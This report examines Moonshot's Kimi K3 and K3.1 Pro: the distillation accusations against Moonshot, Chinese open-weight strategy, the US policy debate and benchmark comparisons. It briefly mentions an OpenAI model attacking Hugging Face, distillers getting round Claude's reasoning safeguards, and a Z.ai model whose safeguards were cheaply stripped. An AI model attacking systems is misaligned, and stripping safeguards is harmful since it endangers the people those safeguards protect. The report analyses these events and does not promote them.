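Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so Chinese developers get access through proxy services that control large numbers of accounts and replace those that Anthropic bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

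The company then sends prompts aimed at the abilities it wants its own model to learn. A single request for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Claude's reasoning is especially valuable because it gives the new model a method to imitate as well as an answer. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of that reasoning, so distillers look for ways to get the full text.

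For a programming task, the company might save the request, Claude's reasoning, the commands it ran and the finished code. It would then remove poor examples and train its own model to predict the remaining ones, token by token. It can also have Claude write new tasks for reinforcement learning or grade another model's answers.

Moonshot merged nine teacher models into K3 through on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher's probability for each token. Saved replies from Claude contain only text, so Moonshot could not have used them in this step. But K3 would still have learned from Claude indirectly if Moonshot had trained any of the nine teachers on Claude's answers.

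### Anthropic's accusation in February 2026

Anthropic had accused Moonshot of this before. On 23 February it said three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Moonshot's requests concerned agent work, programming, data analysis, computer use and vision. Later it also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic traced the campaign to Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is fairly specific evidence of who sent the requests, but Anthropic did not publish the metadata, so outsiders cannot check the match.

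### The evidence published in September

Two much more detailed documents appeared in September. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, which Stan (2026) reported on 9 September in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. On 10 September, Anthropic released a report on the misuse of Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

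Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, nearly seven times the February figure. Other Chinese companies used Claude heavily too. The daily averages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
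| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic found that when customers sent requests to Kimi, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of them to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, mostly to Claude's Opus models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, found a way around the measures that hide Claude's full reasoning, and used the results for training.

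Forwarding requests also exposed customers' data to an American company they had not chosen to deal with. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be linked to the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. An engineer sent working passwords and internal code from several large Chinese companies.

The NSA, CISA and FBI claim in their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3 and GPT-4o data to train K2. They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

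Anthropic's report does not support the claim about Fable 5. Its account of Moonshot names only Opus, and it says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable. The only company it describes targeting Fable is Z.ai, which stopped trying to extract the model's hacking skills because of Fable's safeguards. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, but their section on Moonshot gives no dates or quantities for the Fable 5 data.

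The advisory also contains errors. It claims DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The 18 models it lists for Moonshot include both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same model. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights for anyone to use. These mistakes don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

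The evidence that Moonshot collected answers from Opus is stronger than the evidence that it trained on them. Anthropic can see the requests sent to its own models, and it gives numbers of accounts and exchanges in its report. It can see much less of what happens to Claude's answers once they leave its service, and it does not explain in the report how it knows that Moonshot trained on them. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with Moonshot and supports tighter limits on China's access to chips.

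### The replies

Moonshot did not respond to The Next Web's request for comment in July, but Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied to the accusation on X on 23 July. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. China also rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

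Several AI experts outside the company called the accusation "political" or "reckless" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). They said Washington had not justified its claims and that copyright does not protect a model's output. The copyright point is a good answer to officials such as Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, who had called the alleged copying "a heist" of intellectual property. It is a weaker answer to Anthropic, which complains of fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, because a company can commit fraud or break a contract without infringing copyright.

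### Whether Moonshot had time to copy Fable 5

Xian's dates are wrong, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3. He may have been thinking of when access resumed after Anthropic suspended the model, since Arena also counted only votes from 1 July onwards when it recalculated Fable 5's coding score.

Even 37 days is far too short to pre-train a model of K3's size on trillions of tokens and then post-train it in several stages, so Moonshot must have done most of the pre-training before Fable 5 came out. Fable 5's answers could have contributed only near the end, such as by serving as extra fine-tuning examples or as grades in reinforcement learning. Moonshot could have used them that late. During its own earlier campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

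The short interval is therefore a good argument against K3 being mainly a copy of Fable 5, but not against the accusation about Opus. Earlier Opus models had been available for months, and Anthropic had recorded Moonshot's use of Claude since before February.

### How much of K3's ability copying could explain

Claude's answers would have made up a tiny part of K3's training text. If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 useful tokens, they would total 46 billion, or about 0.3% of the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used to pre-train K2. Some of the exchanges also probably came too late to be used in training K3.

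But a small amount of text can have a large effect in post-training, where a model learns how to use what it already knows. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can substantially improve programming, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. K3 also does best at programming and agent work, and is weaker at research-level physics. One would expect that pattern from copying aimed at programming and agent work, but reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check would produce much the same pattern, and Moonshot did a great deal of that.

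Copying from Opus cannot fully explain K3's performance. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on nearly every test in Moonshot's table, and a model that only imitates another would not normally beat it so consistently. The amount of copying does not predict performance either. Alibaba collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot over the same three months and, according to Anthropic, used Claude's answers in several Qwen models. Yet no Qwen model ranked above K3 on the Intelligence Index in July.

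K3's size and design can be explained without Claude. Moonshot had already tested the main new parts on smaller models. Pre-training probably gave K3 most of its knowledge, and Claude's answers, if Moonshot used them, probably made the later training faster and cheaper. They may also have given reinforcement learning a better starting point, in which case some of the gains from that stage would depend on Claude too.

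A direct test would be to train the same base model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without. Only Moonshot can do this, because it has released neither K3's base model nor its training data.

### Why sounding like Claude proves little

People often suspect copying when a model writes like a rival or gives the rival's name as its own. Deliberate distillation can cause either, but so can training on web text, which includes many public conversations with Claude. A model can pick up Claude's phrases and even its name from that text without its developer ever sending Claude a request.

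If Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude, a user who asked Kimi its name and got "Claude" might have been talking to Claude. An answer from the downloaded weights would come from K3, but it still wouldn't show whether K3 learned to call itself Claude through deliberate copying or from ordinary web text.

Forwarding could also have distorted tests that evaluators ran through Moonshot's API, as Artificial Analysis did at the launch. Anthropic's report does not specify which Kimi models were affected and gives no evidence that evaluators received Claude's answers. vLLM ran the downloaded weights on GPQA Diamond and got about the same score as Moonshot had reported, so K3 can reach that score without Claude.

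### What followed

The remedies in both September documents are mainly technical. The three agencies advised American developers to watch for unusual accounts, share information, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers would make the collected data less useful, but customers mistaken for distillers would also get worse answers without knowing it.

Anthropic banned accounts linked to the campaigns and began requiring some users to verify their identity. It also strengthened the protection of Claude's hidden reasoning in Fable 5.1. Moonshot could still do business in the United States after the accusation. Microsoft's GitHub added K3 to Copilot two weeks after Kratsios's post.

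By late November, the crackdown on distillation and new chip restrictions were threatening Chinese model development, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. That estimate concerns chips, so it doesn't show how much losing access to Claude would slow Moonshot.

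## Kimi K3 in the rivalry between the United States and China

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July Beijing time, the day President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech in favour of open source. Within days, some officials in Washington were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described America's lead in AI as shrinking by the month.

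### Why Chinese companies release weights

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) found that Chinese developers earn little at home from chatbots and other text services, so they depend increasingly on customers abroad. Moonshot's foreign sales were already higher than its Chinese sales in February. Free weights are a cheap way to reach foreign developers, who can try the model without signing a contract and may later pay for the API.

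Outside users also improve the models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements that attract more users. By March, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Moonshot benefited similarly when an independent programmer sped up its FlashKDA code.

Open weights also let foreign customers who distrust a server in Beijing run the model elsewhere. This helps Moonshot cope with the shortage of chips, because those customers don't use its hardware.

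A company can also influence technical standards when others adopt its designs. After Moonshot released K3, the vLLM team changed its caching software to suit KDA, and Z.ai adopted KDA in one of its own models. These changes make later KDA models easier to run.

Free models also hold down rivals' prices, because any host can offer them for little more than the cost of running them. But this limits what the developer can charge too. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the long-term viability of these companies' business strategies as uncertain. Moonshot has tried to address the problem through K3's licence, which requires large hosts to negotiate with the company. Alibaba has instead kept some of its models closed.

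### Openness as state policy

The Chinese government has its own reasons to favour open models. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes over five years. A day earlier, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, had signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

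Two government documents issued around the time of the conference had the same themes. China's state planning agency wrote of "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South", and its internet regulator of "respecting diverse governance models", according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments. One of the specialists, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, thought cheap open models gave Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, Zheng (2026) interpreted Xi's speech as a bid for a leading role in setting global AI standards.

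Graylin found that the developers seemed to care more about commercial considerations than political ones. The heads of Chinese AI laboratories told him the government was not pressing them to close their weights. But they have a reason to play down the state's role, because state ownership can put off foreign customers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, calls open release a deliberate state strategy. The report quotes a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and says state investors and subsidised computing help Chinese developers withstand heavy losses.

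Both accounts can be true, since Moonshot has good business reasons to release its weights and the government can support the practice because it also serves national aims. DigiChina's introduction calls the timing of K3's launch "seemingly coordinated" with the conference, but a company could choose that week for the publicity. Samm Sacks, another contributor, found Moonshot's stand rather bare, with free tokens for visitors who followed the company on social media. The Beijing Municipal Government announced K3 on its website the next day, which shows that officials approved of the model but not that they directed Moonshot.

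### Signs that Beijing may limit releases

Ten days before the launch, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reported that officials had spent a month discussing restrictions with technology companies. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. Two sources said the proposals covered both open and closed models, though they might apply only to future models. One said officials had also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law.

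In May, legal experts had proposed a possible scheme in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would undergo a security review. The most sensitive models could not be released publicly, or could be used only within China.

Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wants the kind of control over dangerous models that Washington was already exercising. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that Beijing could also be motivated by fear of losing technology and know-how to foreigners.

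These talks are hard to reconcile with what the laboratory heads told Graylin. He suggests that the heads had not been informed, that officials disagreed, or that the plan was narrower than a general move to closed weights. Kristy Loke, writing in the same collection, expects Beijing to ban clear misuse and test risky models, but thinks it has little reason to impose a blanket ban.

Moonshot nevertheless released K3's weights on 27 July, nearly three weeks after Potkin's article, and in October it was planning to release those of K3.1 Pro. In November the two House committees still described the restrictions as something Beijing had reportedly considered.

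### The June order on Fable and Mythos

The United States had recently restricted two American models, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) discussed the launch alongside this restriction, which it described as the American government's withdrawal of the models a month earlier.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Department of Commerce ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign users only, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

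Fable 5 probably returned on 1 July, based on Randy Xian's reply and Arena's recalculated coding score. Potkin reported that by 7 July the government had lifted the export controls on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards. Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations.

If the 1 July date is right, customers lost access to Fable 5 for just under three weeks. The suspension strengthened the case for open weights, especially outside the United States. It does not make Chinese suppliers more dependable in the long run, since Beijing could stop them from releasing newer models.

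### The American argument over Chinese models

The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a serious cyberattack and protect the American lead, according to Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). It had also weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

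Some of the arguments for limits predate K3. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argued in June that dependence on Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage over other countries (CNAS, 2026). Wide use could also spread the party's ideology and introduce security weaknesses into foreign systems, even if nobody in Beijing intended it. CNAS wants governments to judge Chinese models by what they can do, not just by how far they trail American ones, since a model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous even if a better one exists.

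The open letter that Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared on 24 July took the other side. Its signatories had grown from 25 companies to 77 organisations by 27 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). OpenAI and Google were among those that joined. Michele Catasta, president of the programming company Replit, said a ban would set "an awful precedent" and that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices.

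Forlini noted that other signatories besides Nvidia had commercial reasons to oppose a ban. Replit builds its products on other companies' models. OpenAI may have feared that the government would go on to decide which American models could be sold. It had already had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic did not sign. At K3's launch, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, had argued that American laboratories were unlikely to lobby against open models unless they saw them as serious competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to such suspicions on 27 July, writing on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he said that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from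 competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he feared that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing a defence could take years. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, tighter chip controls and action against distillation. He opposed a ban, which would have given Anthropic a commercial advantage, but the last two measures would also help it against Chinese competitors.

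An incident in July supports the letter's argument. Loke writes that when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models, defenders used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after an American model had refused to help. This shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but one case cannot settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

A third group wanted the United States to compete with open models of its own. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By mid-October the government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open models or added Chinese developers to the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist, over distillation, though Z.ai was already on the list. *Washington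 Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described the American approach as a mixture of technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American alternatives.

### American companies that use Chinese models

Three companies told the House committees how they use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

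DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had also approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operations. That threshold is low, so the count measures how many families DoorDash tried seriously, but not how much of its work they did.

Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Composer 2 is evidence of demand for Moonshot's earlier work, not for K3. Replit had tested K3 by late July, and Catasta called it "pretty exceptional" at design.

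Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer, so sales figures would not reflect their use of Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises part of the House report. But downloads are also an unreliable measure of use, because a company may download a model many times without using it in a product, or download it once and serve millions of people.

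### The House report of 20 November

The chairmen of the two House committees, Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had begun their investigation in April. Their announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), already named Moonshot. They added DoorDash to the investigation in July, and said on 31 July, four days after Moonshot released K3's weights, that it was continuing. The finished report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, has five main findings.

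| Finding | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| American companies widely use Chinese open models, often in ways that are hard to track | Chinese models' 41% share of downloads |
| Low cost, easy customisation and strong performance attract users, and America lacks a competitive alternative | The best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones |
| Much of China's apparent progress comes from American models | The September advisory on distillation |
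| Beijing uses open release to create dependence, and developers have begun to charge | State Council policy and new licence terms |
| The risks are growing as the models improve | A Z.ai model that can build complete cyberattacks |

The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

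The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can run a model's weights on American servers without any connection to the developer, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. A model is also often easier to replace than a phone mast. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take up to six months, though it said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. But models are harder to trace than equipment, as Composer 2 showed, because a company may not know that a product it buys contains one.

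The chairmen's point about licences fits K3, whose terms for hosts are stricter than K2's, although the chairmen may also have had other models in mind. A company that still has K2 can keep using it under the old terms. It would become more dependent on Moonshot only if it needed newer models and found no good alternative.

The evidence about security is more worrying. Reducing the safeguards on the Z.ai model cost an estimated $4,400, and the model then refused 3% to 6% of dangerous requests instead of about 95%. The chairmen also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A programmer could miss such a fault because the code might pass every ordinary test.

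In another example, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks in late September and early October. The break-ins show the danger of freely available weights, but limits on American businesses would not have stopped them. The committees also found a Chinese military tender that specified DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the tender alone does not show that they are unsafe for American companies to use.

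The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. They also propose an American open-weight programme, regular testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The bill of materials would help with the tracing problem whether or not Congress restricted Chinese models.

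According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), none of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, supported the report and said companies would always put low costs ahead of security. Chinese state media had attacked the investigation in August. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

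### How far behind Chinese models are

One way to measure the gap is to count how many months earlier an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, a figure Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress.

K3 came much closer on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The first publicly released American model to score higher was Fable 5, on 9 June, so K3 was about five weeks behind by that measure. On the July version of the index, the points gap had also narrowed sharply since spring.

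| Date in 2026 | Leading American model | Leading Chinese open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of April | GPT-5.5, about 55 | Kimi K2.6, about 44 | 11 points |
| Mid-July, before K3 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 points |
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5, 59.9 | Kimi K3, 57.1 | 2.8 points |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, 61 | Kimi K3, 57.1 | about 4 points |

The gap is smallest just after a Chinese launch, and after K3's it began to widen again within eight days. The gap also varies by test, and K3 was much further behind in hacking and research-level physics. K3 is therefore good evidence that the gap in general office work and programming had become very small in July, but not that Chinese developers had caught up in everything.

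In hacking, the gap was about five months in September. That month, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. The estimate covers one ability in one model and comes from a competitor, though the government's standards agency also rated it the most capable open model in cybersecurity.

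K3 puts a rough upper limit of about six months on the general gap in December, as measured by the July index. It had already passed every American model released to the public before Fable 5, so the lag would be about that long even if no later Chinese model had improved on it. Better Chinese models since then could make the gap shorter, but harder tests could make it longer because K3 did relatively badly on some of the most difficult problems.

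All these estimates compare released models, but the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they are still testing or have chosen to hold back. Anthropic released Opus 5 eight days after K3's launch, so Opus 5 must have been largely finished when Moonshot announced K3. OpenAI was already testing GPT-6 in July, when the model attacked Hugging Face, but did not release it to the public until September. If OpenAI had the model about two months before releasing it, a five-week gap between public models would mean a gap of about three months between the laboratories.

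Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and the government's talks about restricting overseas access covered some of them. It is not known how long Moonshot had K3 before launching it. The gap between the two countries' laboratories could therefore be wider or narrower than public scores indicate. In July it was probably wider, because both leading American companies had a stronger model close to release.

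## Kimi K3.1 Pro, rival open models and Moonshot's business up to December 2026

Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model for at most about three months. By late October, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released models that ranked above it. Moonshot then regained first place with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. It announced the model on 23 October (24 October in Beijing) and released the weights on 4 November.

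### The models that passed K3

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, a week before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (the number probably stands for 17 October) and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied for first among models with downloadable weights. K3's weights had been public since July, so K3 must have ranked below both.

| Model | Developer | Weights on 27 October | Index v5 |
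|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Promised | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | Released | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Released | 32 |

DeepSeek's model was strongest at programming. It scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, and no other open-weight model, including K3.1 Pro, scored higher. The benchmark has 132 private tasks from open-source projects, and a change scores zero if it has any fault that would stop a maintainer from accepting it.

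*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) also lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Meta's Muse Wonder among the models that K3.1 Pro overtook. If MiMo's weights are public, that model scored at most 32 on version 5.

Meta's strongest model is almost certainly closed. Le Fil IA's *Le modèle chinois Kimi K3.1 Pro rattrape peu à peu Claude Opus* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, says the three models ranked above K3.1 Pro at its launch came from Anthropic and Meta, but Artificial Analysis counted K3.1 Pro as the top open-weight model. Franzen and Le Fil IA seem to disagree about whether Meta was ahead, though they may mean different models, since Artificial Analysis lists one called Muse Wonder Full.

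### Why the index scores cannot be compared directly

K3 scored 57 on the Index in July, and K3.1 Pro scored 46 in late October. K3.1 Pro is the better model despite its lower score. Artificial Analysis replaced many of the tests between the two dates, so the scores are not comparable.

| Index version | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, July | 57 | – | 60 |
| 4.3.2, October | 44 | 55 | 58 |
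| 5, from 27 October | 32 or less | 46 | 58 |

The first of these changes came on 4 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) issued version 4.2. The firm removed GPQA Diamond, on which the leading models all scored above 90%, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents. It also gave more weight to private tests, which developers cannot train on. By version 5, tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the Index.

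On version 4.3.2, K3.1 Pro was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open or soon-to-be-open model had scored so highly against the frontier before. But K3 had come about as close in July, when it was 2.8 points behind Claude Fable 5.

Four days after the launch, K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the same Opus model on version 5. Four tests account for nearly all of that gap.

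| Test | Weight in v5 | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

Artificial Analysis had also dropped GDPval-AA, the test of work documents, on which K3.1 Pro nearly matched Opus 5.5. So the gap widened because the tests changed. The older version is a fair guide for a company that wants a model to produce office documents, while version 5 shows more clearly how far K3.1 Pro trails in science.

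Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one continuous scale. By that measure, K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an American closed model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, which does not name the American model. Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5.

### What the further training changed

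Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more computation spent on post-training. Moonshot trained it with reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of work together, whereas for K3 it had trained nine separate models and merged them. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro improved in every field.

All the scores below come from Artificial Analysis, and each row uses the same test for both models.

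| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 13% | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 8% | 34% |
| AutomationBench | 58% | 73% |
| HLE-Diamond | 27% | 37% |
| GDP.pdf | 22% | 31% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40.5% | 45% |
| SciCode | 59% | 61% |

On GDPval-AA, K3.1 Pro gained 312 Elo points, which means that judges would prefer its documents to K3's about 86% of the time.

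The biggest gains are in multi-step agent tasks. Scores rose less on tests that depend more on knowledge, such as Humanity's Last Exam, as expected from a model with the same pre-training, since pre-training supplies most of a model's knowledge.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 had a weight of 10% in the October index, so the large jump on that test alone contributed about half of K3.1 Pro's 11-point gain over K3. On Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, Moonshot's in-house test of long programming tasks, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. K3 could evidently program much better than its 13% on Terminal-Bench suggested, and was probably failing many terminal tasks for reasons that training could fix, such as faulty commands. The vLLM team had already found that K3 sometimes wrote tool calls that vLLM could not read.

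Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about one task lower than Artificial Analysis's figure. It also reports 51.7 on SWE-Marathon, compared with 46.3 for Opus 5.5 and 42.5 for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Moonshot places K3.1 Pro 25 points behind Opus 5.5 and 30 behind Astra, which agrees with the independent results.

In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking from an open-source anatomical model with 402 muscle components. Over 167 rounds, it tested and revised the program that controls the muscles. At first the simulated person collapsed within seconds, but it eventually walked for 11.2 seconds. Moonshot chose this example itself, as it did the K3 examples.

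Moonshot said it had reduced the model's hacking ability, but the score on Artificial Analysis's version of CyberGym, a software-security test, rose from 58% to 95%, according to Franzen. Both could be true if the gain came from skills such as finding flaws rather than writing working attacks.

### Why some reports give 3 trillion parameters

Moonshot's model card for K3.1 Pro lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as for K3, because post-training changes the values of the parameters and adds hardly any new ones. The number of active parameters is still 104 billion. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) and Franzen both call K3.1 Pro a 3-trillion-parameter model, and Moonshot itself rounds the number up to "3T-class".

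The two Kimi models therefore appear to share the record for the largest open-weight model. K3.1 Pro has its own licence, so a company switching from K3 should check the terms again.

### Results after the weights came out

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that the files were on Hugging Face by 5 November. By then K3.1 Pro also ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, which is run by the same company as the Arena votes.

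Agent Arena looks for signs of success or failure in real working sessions rather than asking users to choose between two answers. These signs include a user confirming that a task is done, complaining or correcting the agent, and a command producing an error. Agent Arena then estimates how much better or worse each model does than the average. 问舟 (2026) reported these results, which draw on more than 17,500 sessions, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

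| Measure, compared with the average model | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.9% | +5.1% |
| Reliability of terminal commands | −4.5% | +7.9% |
| Praise compared with complaints | +1.3% | +7.7% |

K3 was worse than average at terminal commands, and K3.1 Pro was well above average. This supports the idea that Moonshot fixed a specific weakness, and the evidence comes from ordinary use, not a benchmark Moonshot could have trained for. However, K3.1 Pro ranked only 13th when closed models were included. It was fourth among open models at finishing tasks to the user's stated satisfaction, although it came first for responding to corrections.

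On 4 December EconoTimes still placed K3.1 Pro among the strongest open-weight models, with a score of 46 to 47 on the Intelligence Index, and named no open model ahead of it. The leading closed models scored 11 to 12 points higher.

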